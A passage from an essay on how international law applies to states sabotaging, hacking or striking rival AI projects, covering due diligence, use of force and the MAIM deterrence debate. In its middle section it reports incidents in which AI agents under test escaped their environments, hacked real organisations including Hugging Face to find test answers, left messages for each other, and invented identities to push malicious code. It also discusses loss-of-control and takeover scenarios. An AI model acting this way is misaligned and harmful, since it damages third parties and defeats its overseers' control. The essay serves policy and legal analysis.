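That last point helps B somewhat. If A's run would inevitably produce a system that escaped everyone's control, B would not have to wait until the last moment to act. But B would need evidence about this particular run, not just a general theory that superintelligence is dangerous. It would also have to show that talks, a request to inspect the project or an offer to help with its safeguards could not work. A could answer that its national AI programme is itself an essential interest. If B has been racing to build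 the same thing, A could also argue that B helped to create the danger, which may be the most awkward objection for B.

France's public position helps B even less. France does not rule out pleading necessity in response to a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack but poses a serious and imminent danger. A's training run is not a cyberattack, and even in response to one, France's measures would remain peaceful and would not seriously harm the other state's vital interests.

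### A hosted model that A's agents use for hacking

If A's military intelligence service uses a model hosted in a commercial data centre in A to break into B's ministries, the hacking is A's act, because the service is an organ of the state. This is true even if software chose the individual steps. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* reaches the same conclusion for any AI system that a state organ deploys.

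B still has to identify a breach. If the hackers disable B's tax system, B can probably call it intervention. If they only copy files, whether there is a breach depends on the disputed status of sovereignty as a rule. A government that shares France's view can treat the theft as unlawful and consider countermeasures, while one that shares Britain's view may have to settle for retorsion. A strict rule of sovereignty therefore bars B from tampering with A's training run, but it also gives B a right to respond when A's spies enter its networks.

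If A has broken international law, B may be able to disable the accounts or servers that the hackers use. Shutting down the whole data centre would be much harder to justify, because it would punish banks and shops for the conduct of an intelligence service. B could ask the company to close the accounts, but that would not help if A's intelligence service runs its own copy of the model.

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had misused its Claude Code tool to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. If the accusation is right, a foreign victim would have a complaint against China, but not against the United States merely because the model was American. It would need a separate legal ground for disabling servers in the United States. *The Impact of AI-Enabled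 Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) discusses the report and describes a workshop held the same week, where participants differed on how much AI changes such operations. The published conclusion was that the operations may be harder to detect and larger in scale, but that existing law still applies.

A could also lend the model to a criminal gang and let the gang choose its victims. Under the effective-control test, the gang's attacks would probably not count as A's acts, but A's support could still be unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the Court did not hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, but it found that arming and training them broke international law. France suggests that financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks against it could even count as a use of force.

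### An AI agent that escapes from a company's tests

The law provides less recourse when nobody ordered the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI's fuller account that August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

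Knowledge is important for the legal analysis, and accounts of who knew what differ slightly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI later acknowledged that in late May one internal team had seen some forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for each other. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was and allowed testing to resume. By 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

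Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were offline, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one carried on. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which an outside partner was testing its models and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

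OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, but a similar intrusion could easily happen across a border. If OpenAI were in State A and Hugging Face in State B, the intrusion would not be A's act, because a company is not an organ of the state and nobody in government gave instructions for the intrusion or controlled it. B could complain only about what A failed to do.

Under the duty of due diligence, a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The classic authority is the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

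Britain won that case, but it now doubts that the duty binds states in cyberspace. UN members wrote the duty into a voluntary norm, which Britain takes as a sign that customary law does not yet include it. France and Estonia consider the duty binding. Australia expects a state that knows of an unlawful act and can stop it to take reasonable steps to do so. The United States sees too little evidence for a general legal duty but says that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps to address" it. None of the five states defends a government that ignores a clear warning.

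B's case runs into trouble earlier, because A did not know. A company's knowledge is not automatically its government's, and even OpenAI's leaders did not fully know what had happened. The American think tank IAPS complains in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that policymakers learn about such events only if companies choose to tell them. This gives governments a bad incentive to ask their AI companies fewer questions, because they then have less knowledge to answer for. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from the close watch Albania kept on the strait. By the same reasoning, a government with inspectors inside its AI companies would find it harder to plead ignorance. A duty to report escapes would expose A to more legal claims, but it would give B a much earlier warning.

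While the agent is active, B can expel it from B's own systems and alert A without needing a legal excuse for either. If A ignores the warning, B could consider countermeasures, but not force, if it follows France's view. B might have a plea of necessity if the agent were disabling hospitals, nobody in A responded, and only a brief intrusion into A's network could stop it. The known incidents of 2026 fell far short of these conditions. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, and two of Anthropic's three victims learned of their intrusions only after they had ended.

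Much changes when the tester belongs to the state, as a British case shows. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, discovered on 28 July that agents it was testing had targeted real people and organisations. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

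Attribution would be straightforward here. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd if a government could avoid responsibility because its software had exceeded its own. Whether Britain would have broken international law is a separate question. If an agent had broken into a computer in France, the French position would suggest a breach of sovereignty. Britain could reply that an accident is not coercion and that no other rule applied.

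Governments that build agents for real cyber operations are taking a larger risk. Just Security warns that such agents could escape control and cause escalation. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state can be responsible even before it deploys a system, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with the law. In *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked UN members to consider whether existing law is enough for increasingly autonomous tools.

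### Why fear of lawful research is not enough

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), like Hendrycks and colleagues, traces sabotage to the fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage or build a system that does not do what its makers intend. Neither would in itself breach international law. States routinely seek advantages through research, and no general rule limits how capable a model may become. If A's research is lawful, B has no prior wrong to respond to and cannot justify its sabotage as a countermeasure, even if its fear is sincere.

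B's best reply is that A has a duty to regulate dangerous research. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law obliges states to protect life against such threats, including those that arise on their territory and cause harm abroad. If so, A might commit a wrong by letting a company run an extremely dangerous project without supervision. That would strengthen B's position, but only to a limited extent. A government that inspects the project and can halt it may have met its duty even if B is still afraid. If A does nothing at all, B's countermeasures would have to push A towards regulating, which secretly corrupting one model would not do.

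An agreement between the two states would give B a stronger legal basis for responding. If A and B had promised each other not to train models above a certain size, a larger run by A would breach that promise. B would still have to prove that the run took place, and its response would have to stay below the threshold of force.

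## Use of force and self-defence against a future AI threat

Countermeasures must stay below the threshold of force, and a state cannot plead necessity to justify crossing it. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside even by agreement. CCDCOE notes that lawyers frequently describe the ban on force as such a norm. State B can therefore lawfully destroy State A's training cluster only with A's consent, in self-defence, or with the Security Council's authority.

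Bombing the cluster is a use of force even if the building is empty and a private company owns it. But most cyber operations do far less damage than a bomb, so B's lawyers must first work out whether they count as force.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional force. The International Court of Justice had used the phrase "scale and effects" in the Nicaragua case only to identify armed attacks, which is a higher threshold, and the Manual's experts borrowed it for uses of force. Michael Schmitt, the law professor who directed the project, recounts this in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force.) Schmitt had argued in 1999 that force could include operations that cause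 no damage or injury, partly because the Court had counted arming and training guerrillas as force. No standard existed for judging such operations, so he proposed a list of factors, which the experts adopted and extended.

The table applies eight of these factors, as the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard listed them in 2022, to a hidden fault that B plants in A's training run.

| Factor | What it measures | The hidden fault |
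|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm to people, property and important national interests | Nobody is hurt, but a company loses months of work |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm appears | Perhaps months later |
| Directness | How closely the harm follows from the act | Close for the model, loose for A's wider economy |
| Invasiveness | How far the operation enters protected systems | Deep, especially in a secret project |
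| Measurability | Whether anyone can count the harm | Poor, since nobody knows how good the model would have been |
| Military character | Links to military operations | Strong if B's armed forces do it or A's armed forces own the model |
| State involvement | How closely a state is tied to the act | Complete, if B's intelligence service does it |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally leaves such acts alone | Disputed; Corn and Jensen find no rule against cyber sabotage as such |

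No set score on these factors makes an operation a use of force. The Dutch government stresses that they are not binding criteria. They serve mainly to predict how other states will react. The experts' longer list includes the political climate and the attacker's record, so the same fault would look more like a use of force if B planted it in the week it mobilised its army.

An attack is easiest to classify as a use of force when it causes physical destruction. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force. His examples, which the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) repeats, were a meltdown at a nuclear plant, a flood from an opened dam and aircraft crashes. Software that physically ruins A's chips would probably count too, though state practice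 on this is limited. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen observe that no state has said so.

Governments differ more over a disabled hosting service. A short outage that affects people's chatbots is not comparable to armed force. But suppose B shuts down for several weeks a data centre that A's banks and hospitals depend on. Norway says that digital sabotage of a state's banking system, power grid or telecommunications may amount to force, and that other operations causing widespread economic effects and destabilisation may too. The Netherlands has raised a similar possibility. France goes further and accepts that a cyberattack causing "significant physical or economic damage" could be an armed attack, which is a higher threshold than force. Most states have said nothing this specific, and the Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that there was no international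 consensus on classifying a cyberattack as an armed attack if it caused no deaths or physical damage. If the hosting company can move its customers to another region by the evening, B's operation is probably not force even on Norway's view.

A spoiled training run is the weakest candidate for a use of force. A's company might lose a billion dollars, but a loss to one firm is not the widespread destabilisation that Norway has in mind. The answer could change if the model was meant for A's armed forces. France says that penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities could be a use of force even without physical damage. This is awkward for B, because the better its evidence that the run is a military project, the more likely its sabotage is to count as force.

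Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. Under the first Tallinn Manual, threatening an operation is unlawful if the operation itself would be an unlawful use of force. B therefore may not threaten to bomb A's cluster unless it would be entitled to bomb it. This is a problem for MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, to the extent that it relies on threats of physical strikes. A threat to corrupt data does not violate Article 2(4) if the corruption would not amount to force, though it may still be unlawful intervention.

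State A does not threaten force merely by owning a powerful model. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to treat possession alone as an unlawful threat. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* notes this in its discussion of Iran.

### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

Bombing a large training cluster would very probably be grave enough to count as an armed attack, so B's strike would give A a right to strike back. If A is the United States, which recognises no such threshold, a much smaller use of force might also give it that right.

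Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt explains both conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Force is necessary only if the state has exhausted peaceful alternatives or they are unlikely to work. It is proportionate if it is no greater than needed to avert the attack. Suppose state A's military attacks state B using an AI model hosted in a data centre. If B can block the attack at its own network, bombing the data centre is unnecessary. If only bombing will stop the attack, B may hit that data centre but not A's whole chip industry. Proportionality has a separate meaning in the law of armed conflict, where it limits harm to civilians.

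A state that uses force in self-defence must report this to the Security Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the burden of justification falls on the state using force. In a dispute over an AI project, the attacking state would have to prove that the other state's model was dangerous, mostly with intelligence it would rather not publish.

### Attacks under way, imminent attacks and prevention

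Suppose state A's forces are using an AI model to open state B's dams and flood B's towns. B may use necessary and proportionate force to stop an attack that is under way, even if the weapon is new. That force may be directed at the computers that run the model.

Suppose A has ordered the operation but it won't start for another hour. Some lawyers would say B must wait. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame argues in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful unless the Security Council authorises them. But the United States and some other states accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. The classic formula comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the American Secretary of State,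 Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

In 2003 Schmitt proposed a looser reading, the "last window of opportunity". Under it, a state may act if its adversary has irrevocably committed to an attack, has the capability to carry it out, and will soon be beyond the reach of effective defence. An attack can therefore be imminent even if it is months away. The idea appealed to American officials after 11 September 2001, because an attack by terrorists or with a hidden weapon might come without visible preparation.

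Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) lists Australia, Britain, Israel and the United States as having endorsed something like Schmitt's test, and the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement as opposing it. That slightly overstates the opposition, because the 2019 declaration it quotes condemns "pre-emptive attack" and any reinterpretation of Article 51 but doesn't mention the test. Still, support from four states is far too little to change customary law when so many others insist on the narrow rule.

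If any of Schmitt's three conditions is missing, the strike is preventive: it targets a danger that may never become an attack. Schmitt sees no legal basis for preventive force without Security Council authorization. Most international lawyers find it "legally untenable", in the words of legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye. Hendrycks and colleagues propose what they call "preventive sabotage". If that sabotage amounts to force, calling it preventive places it in the category that is hardest to defend.

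### The case for striking a superintelligence project

Some campaigners have tried to fit such a strike within the UN Charter. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence invokes Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Parties could destroy AI hardware even in countries that had not signed. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, arguing that deterrence must also work on governments that wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them.

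A treaty could do part of this work. States that joined would have agreed in advance to limited strikes on their own territory, and consent is one of the accepted justifications for force. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that stayed out, which is the state its members would most want to stop. Against that state they would need an argument that holds without the treaty:

1. A's project will produce a system that gives A decisive power or that nobody can control.
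2. A will use that power against B, or the uncontrolled system will kill people in B.
3. B will have no later chance to prevent this.
4. A strike now would prevent it.
5. Nothing milder would.

B needs all five to be true. If it gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 per cent. Even Schmitt's permissive test requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur".

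**Decisive power or loss of control.** IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a group that automated AI research could widen a small lead. It would improve its systems faster and faster, use them to obstruct its rivals, and eventually develop new weapons. A superintelligence that its makers failed to control might instead take over by itself. Neither outcome is absurd, but a decisive advantage would be hard to gain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that A would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require several difficult technical achievements at once. The political scientist James Fearon argues that B could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

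The date is just as uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved quickly to earlier dates since then, and the paper reports that many people now expect human-level AI within a decade while a few think it has already arrived. B can reasonably take the danger more seriously than it did in 2023, but a general trend in forecasts is poor evidence about what one training run will produce. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues judge that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. If one team of B's analysts gave A's run a 1 per cent chance of producing superintelligence and another gave it 50 per cent, B would have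 no accepted way to decide between them.

In any case, imminence concerns an attack, and these forecasts are only about a technology. The view that human-level AI already exists supports B's case least, because it would mean that A had reached that level without attacking anyone as a result.

Patell and Guest note that governments may doubt whether a rival would want to use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. To justify force in self-defence, state B would need evidence that state A intends to use such an advantage against it, such as war plans or explicit threats. A company's promise to build superintelligence is not a threat against B, even if A's president boasts about winning the AI race.

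B may fear that A will lose control of an AI system even if A has no hostile intent. The lack of intent makes this fear easier to sympathise with but harder to fit into Article 51. If a system escapes from a company in A, its actions are not an attack by A. Lawyers have not even settled whether a state may use force in self-defence against cyberattacks by private groups when no state is responsible for them, and B would be bombing A to prevent an accident.

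B's strongest argument is that it may have no later chance to act. In weighing the legality of Israel's 2025 strike on Iran, Schmitt noted that a finished bomb could be hidden underground, where it would be almost impossible to hit. Model weights are much easier to hide than a bomb, and A can copy them. B's last good opportunity may therefore come before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

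But B could make the same claim about every large training run. Opinio Juris asks whether Iran's "near-term" acquisition of a weapon means a week, a month or a year, and the question is even harder for AI, because A's next model may be only slightly better than the last. B may also have more time than it thinks, because A would still have to turn a finished model into weapons, manufacture them and deploy them, and B might catch up in the meantime.

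It is hard to call a purely preventive strike necessary if it would only postpone the danger. A state already under attack may legally defend itself even if it cannot win. Cohen and Shany observe in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) that Poland had every right to resist Germany in 1939, although it was clear that Poland would lose. In June 2025, according to Middle East Eye, President Donald Trump declared that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, and Israel's prime minister claimed that Iran was renewing its programme at sites that could not be hit. A could respond to a strike in the same way, by rebuilding its cluster in secret under military control and with less attention to safety.

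To justify force against State A's AI project as necessary, State B must show that nothing milder would work. Patell and Guest propose that a leading AI power reassure its rivals, for example with public commitments, limits written into its models' instructions, and rules on who may use the most capable systems. They concede that such promises are hard to trust, because a government that gains overwhelming power may change its mind and would then have little to fear from breaking its word. But reassurance only has to leave B less frightened of A's project than of a war with A. B could ask for such measures, offer the same in return, or seek inspections. Until A has refused, B cannot easily show that force is necessary.

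Supporters of a strike can reply that the stakes should lower the standard of proof. Schmitt argues this about nuclear weapons, saying that states have more leeway when a mistake would threaten their survival. He also notes that in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule out the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival is at stake. But the Court was discussing how a state might defend itself in extreme circumstances, and did not say that fear for survival could replace an armed attack as grounds for self-defence. The argument would also give A and B a right to bomb each other if they were racing, since each could claim that the other's project threatens its existence.

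### From Osirak to Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel feared would be used to make bombs. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, told Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of them, and declared Iraq entitled to redress. It also affirmed the right of all states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

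The United States voted in favour. It explained that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that a state's capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify defensive force. On that reasoning, A could possess a superintelligence without giving B any right to strike. B could answer that Iraq had accepted international inspections, and the inspectors had testified that the safeguards were working, whereas nobody inspects A's clusters on B's behalf. That difference is real, but it is a much stronger argument for demanding inspections than for an airstrike.

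Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 with little public outcry, partly because both governments kept quiet about it. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that such silence does not create a right to destroy weapons programmes by force.

The debate became much sharper in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Several facts that were absent in the case of Iraq supported Israel's position. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, defended the operation as a last resort in the last window of opportunity. Schmitt found plausible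 arguments for and against that view.

The main objections were that Iran had no nuclear weapon and that talks with Washington were due to resume two days later. America's director of national intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Gill concluded that the strikes looked more like preventive war than self-defence. Opinio Juris added that Schmitt had relaxed his own test. In 2022, when rejecting Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, he had required an actual capability to attack, but in Iran's case he required only that it was likely to acquire one soon. Applying the test to A's training run would relax it further, because the run would produce software that might later help to design weapons, rather than a bomb or the material for one.

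When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, even Schmitt saw no basis in anticipatory self-defence. The American letter to the Security Council claimed self-defence for the United States and collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). In April the State Department's legal adviser argued in a memorandum that the attack was the latest round of a years-long armed conflict. Just Security's critique of the memorandum objects that an existing conflict does not show who attacked first or why new force is necessary, and that Trump himself had declared the 2025 war over. Cohen and Shany had found the ongoing-conflict argument reasonable in 2025 but thought it considerably weaker after the ceasefire. B could not use it, since it is at peace with A.

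A has not attacked B, called for B's destruction or broken a safeguards agreement, so B's legal case for striking A's cluster would be weaker than the one Israel had in 2025, which most international lawyers rejected.

The political reaction to such an attack might be milder than the legal one. Canada and Australia backed the 2026 operation against Iran within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, declined to judge its legality, saying it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. Cohen and Shany suggest in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) that many governments treated the attack as "illegal but legitimate", or accepted an old idea that states may do whatever their survival requires. They consider both ideas open to abuse, and attribute much of the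 tolerance to Iran's own conduct, including its massacre of protesters that January. A government that had done nothing comparable and had powerful allies would attract far more sympathy than Iran did.

Gill identifies a few unlawful or doubtful uses of force that other states have more or less excused, among them the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. In each case a negotiated settlement was almost impossible, and the force did not exceed what the emergency required. Other states might similarly excuse a single strike on an isolated cluster after A had refused every offer to talk, but they would not excuse a campaign that also killed A's researchers and threatened its government.

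### Security Council authorisation and the veto

Only the Security Council can make a truly preventive strike lawful. It may authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, even if that threat is neither imminent nor unlawful. B could therefore argue to the Council that lawful research in A has become too dangerous to leave alone, an argument that fails under Article 51. The Council could also order less drastic measures, such as sanctions.

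A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States or China could veto action against a project on its own territory or in a friendly country, such as an American company's cluster in the Gulf. The Council is therefore most likely to act against a project that neither power wants, which would probably belong to a smaller state.

A UN panel considered this problem in 2004, in a passage that Iranians Global attributes to Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General. The panel advised states with good arguments and evidence for preventive military action to take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and states could return to the military option later. This is too optimistic about the veto, because a government may use it only to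 protect itself. B might also object that a system able to improve itself would leave no time for these steps. But evidence good enough to prove that would also be strong evidence that the danger was imminent, and without it B would be asking the world to accept a bombing based on a forecast.

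## The case for sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A government that fears for its survival may act regardless of legal advice. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in March 2025, starts from that possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect each state to disable a rival's project without waiting to find out whether the rival would keep control of its superintelligence. If both governments understand this, the threat should deter them from seeking a monopoly.

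*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the AI powers already have the motive and means to sabotage each other's projects. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and its promises not to use them would not reassure those rivals. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, and a capable state could, for now, disrupt any frontier AI project. The most alarming prospect is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors and quickly widen a small lead.

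The paper arranges B's options on a ladder. B would begin by spying and could move up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, which may involve targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to make the standoff less dangerous. They say governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. Governments should also prepare means of sabotage in advance, build data centres far from towns so that an attack endangers fewer civilians, and let each other verify how the centres are used. Finally, they should avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Governments seem least likely to accept this last proposal, because it would leave a strategic asset within an adversary's reach.

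### The prediction and the recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects with a recommendation that they threaten to do so. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurs the two. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents also blur them, first expecting MAIM to become "the default regime" and then telling the United States what it "must make clear" to its rivals. A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's post, admits that it could have been clearer. The commenter takes the prediction to be that states can watch and cripple each other's projects and have good reason to, and the recommendation to be that they should preserve those conditions as the technology changes.

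Even if the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects is right, the recommendation could still be wrong. The best argument for it is that if states are going to sabotage each other anyway, agreed limits might prevent a war. That argument fails if they would otherwise have left each other alone, because announcing the doctrine would then create the danger.

The prediction has some historical support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. But none of those targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to those of the United States and China, and the Allies were already fighting a world war against Germany.

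The two leading AI powers also do not seem as frightened as the theory requires. Mazarr, a strategist at the think tank RAND, finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking suggest that experts there expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one side suddenly faced the prospect of strategic defeat.

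For MAIM to keep the peace, rivals must be able to see each other's projects, agree on which are intolerable, be able to stop those, and put up with some sabotage without going to war. Critics have disputed all four assumptions.

### Seeing the project

The most detailed criticism of the first assumption is *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. B might see A stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that superintelligence was near, when A was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or B might overlook a powerful new design and discover too late that A had won.

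Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors and that surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can report it. The United States alone has at least a dozen companies working on frontier models, many of them at several sites, and any government that feared sabotage would have a motive to lie about its progress. More spying would help a state judge its rival's progress, but the rival couldn't tell whether the spies were checking on the project or stealing it.

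Anthropic has since provided a rare check on outsiders' estimates. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December that people often overestimate the computing needed to train its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, though the strongest may have needed more. At about the same time Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on three models from August, September and November that the company had not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model was significantly more capable than the best one on sale.

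If B relied on such estimates, it might overestimate the size of A's training runs and sabotage a modest project. It might also miss a dangerous project by ignoring runs below a certain size, because strong models evidently need less computing than outsiders believed. B's spies may know more than researchers who work from public information, but to know about unreleased models they would need a source inside every serious competitor.

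Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into rivals' progress is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the poor visibility would exist anyway, but a government that overestimates its rival in an ordinary race wastes money trying to catch up, whereas under MAIM it attacks. Their reply works only if frightened governments would attack even without the doctrine.

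*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also says that security at an AI company would have to be weak enough for rival states to look in and interfere, yet strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model. (MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.) No company has tried to build security like this, and it is hard to see how one would test it.

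### Agreeing on what is intolerable

A threat can restrain a state only if that state knows what to avoid. In nuclear deterrence the trigger for retaliation is obvious, because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney see no equally clear trigger in AI. A state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war, until its rival had missed the chance to stop it.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment, and expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others. IAPS adds that no fixed level of ability would suddenly make one country supreme, because supremacy depends on how far its models are ahead of its rival's. A very powerful American model would therefore not disempower China if Chinese models remained nearly as good.

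Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation without human researchers. They distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The threshold is not exact, but no rival seems eager to test it.

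The comparison is of limited help because a recursion would be much harder to recognise than a national blackout, even though nobody knows how large a blackout would bring retaliation. A recursion would take place inside a company, and outsiders could hardly tell when AI systems went from doing most of the research to doing all of it. The company itself might be unsure, if human managers still approved plans that they no longer fully understood. B would have to decide whether their approval counted as taking part in the research. If B's own companies were automating research at the same pace, B would also have to explain why only A had crossed the line.

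Speed is another point of dispute. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before B could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, the monitoring that MAIM encourages would let states agree on an earlier line with a wider margin of safety. That is a sensible fallback, but an earlier line would forbid projects that are more obviously ordinary, so more governments would object.

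In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model captures the patterns in text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss, which doesn't cover the second stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. B would also have trouble using the measure because only the developer can readily calculate it. A promise based on loss might slow a race between companies that trust each other's figures, but loss would be a poor basis for deciding when to sabotage a rival's project.

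### Stopping the project

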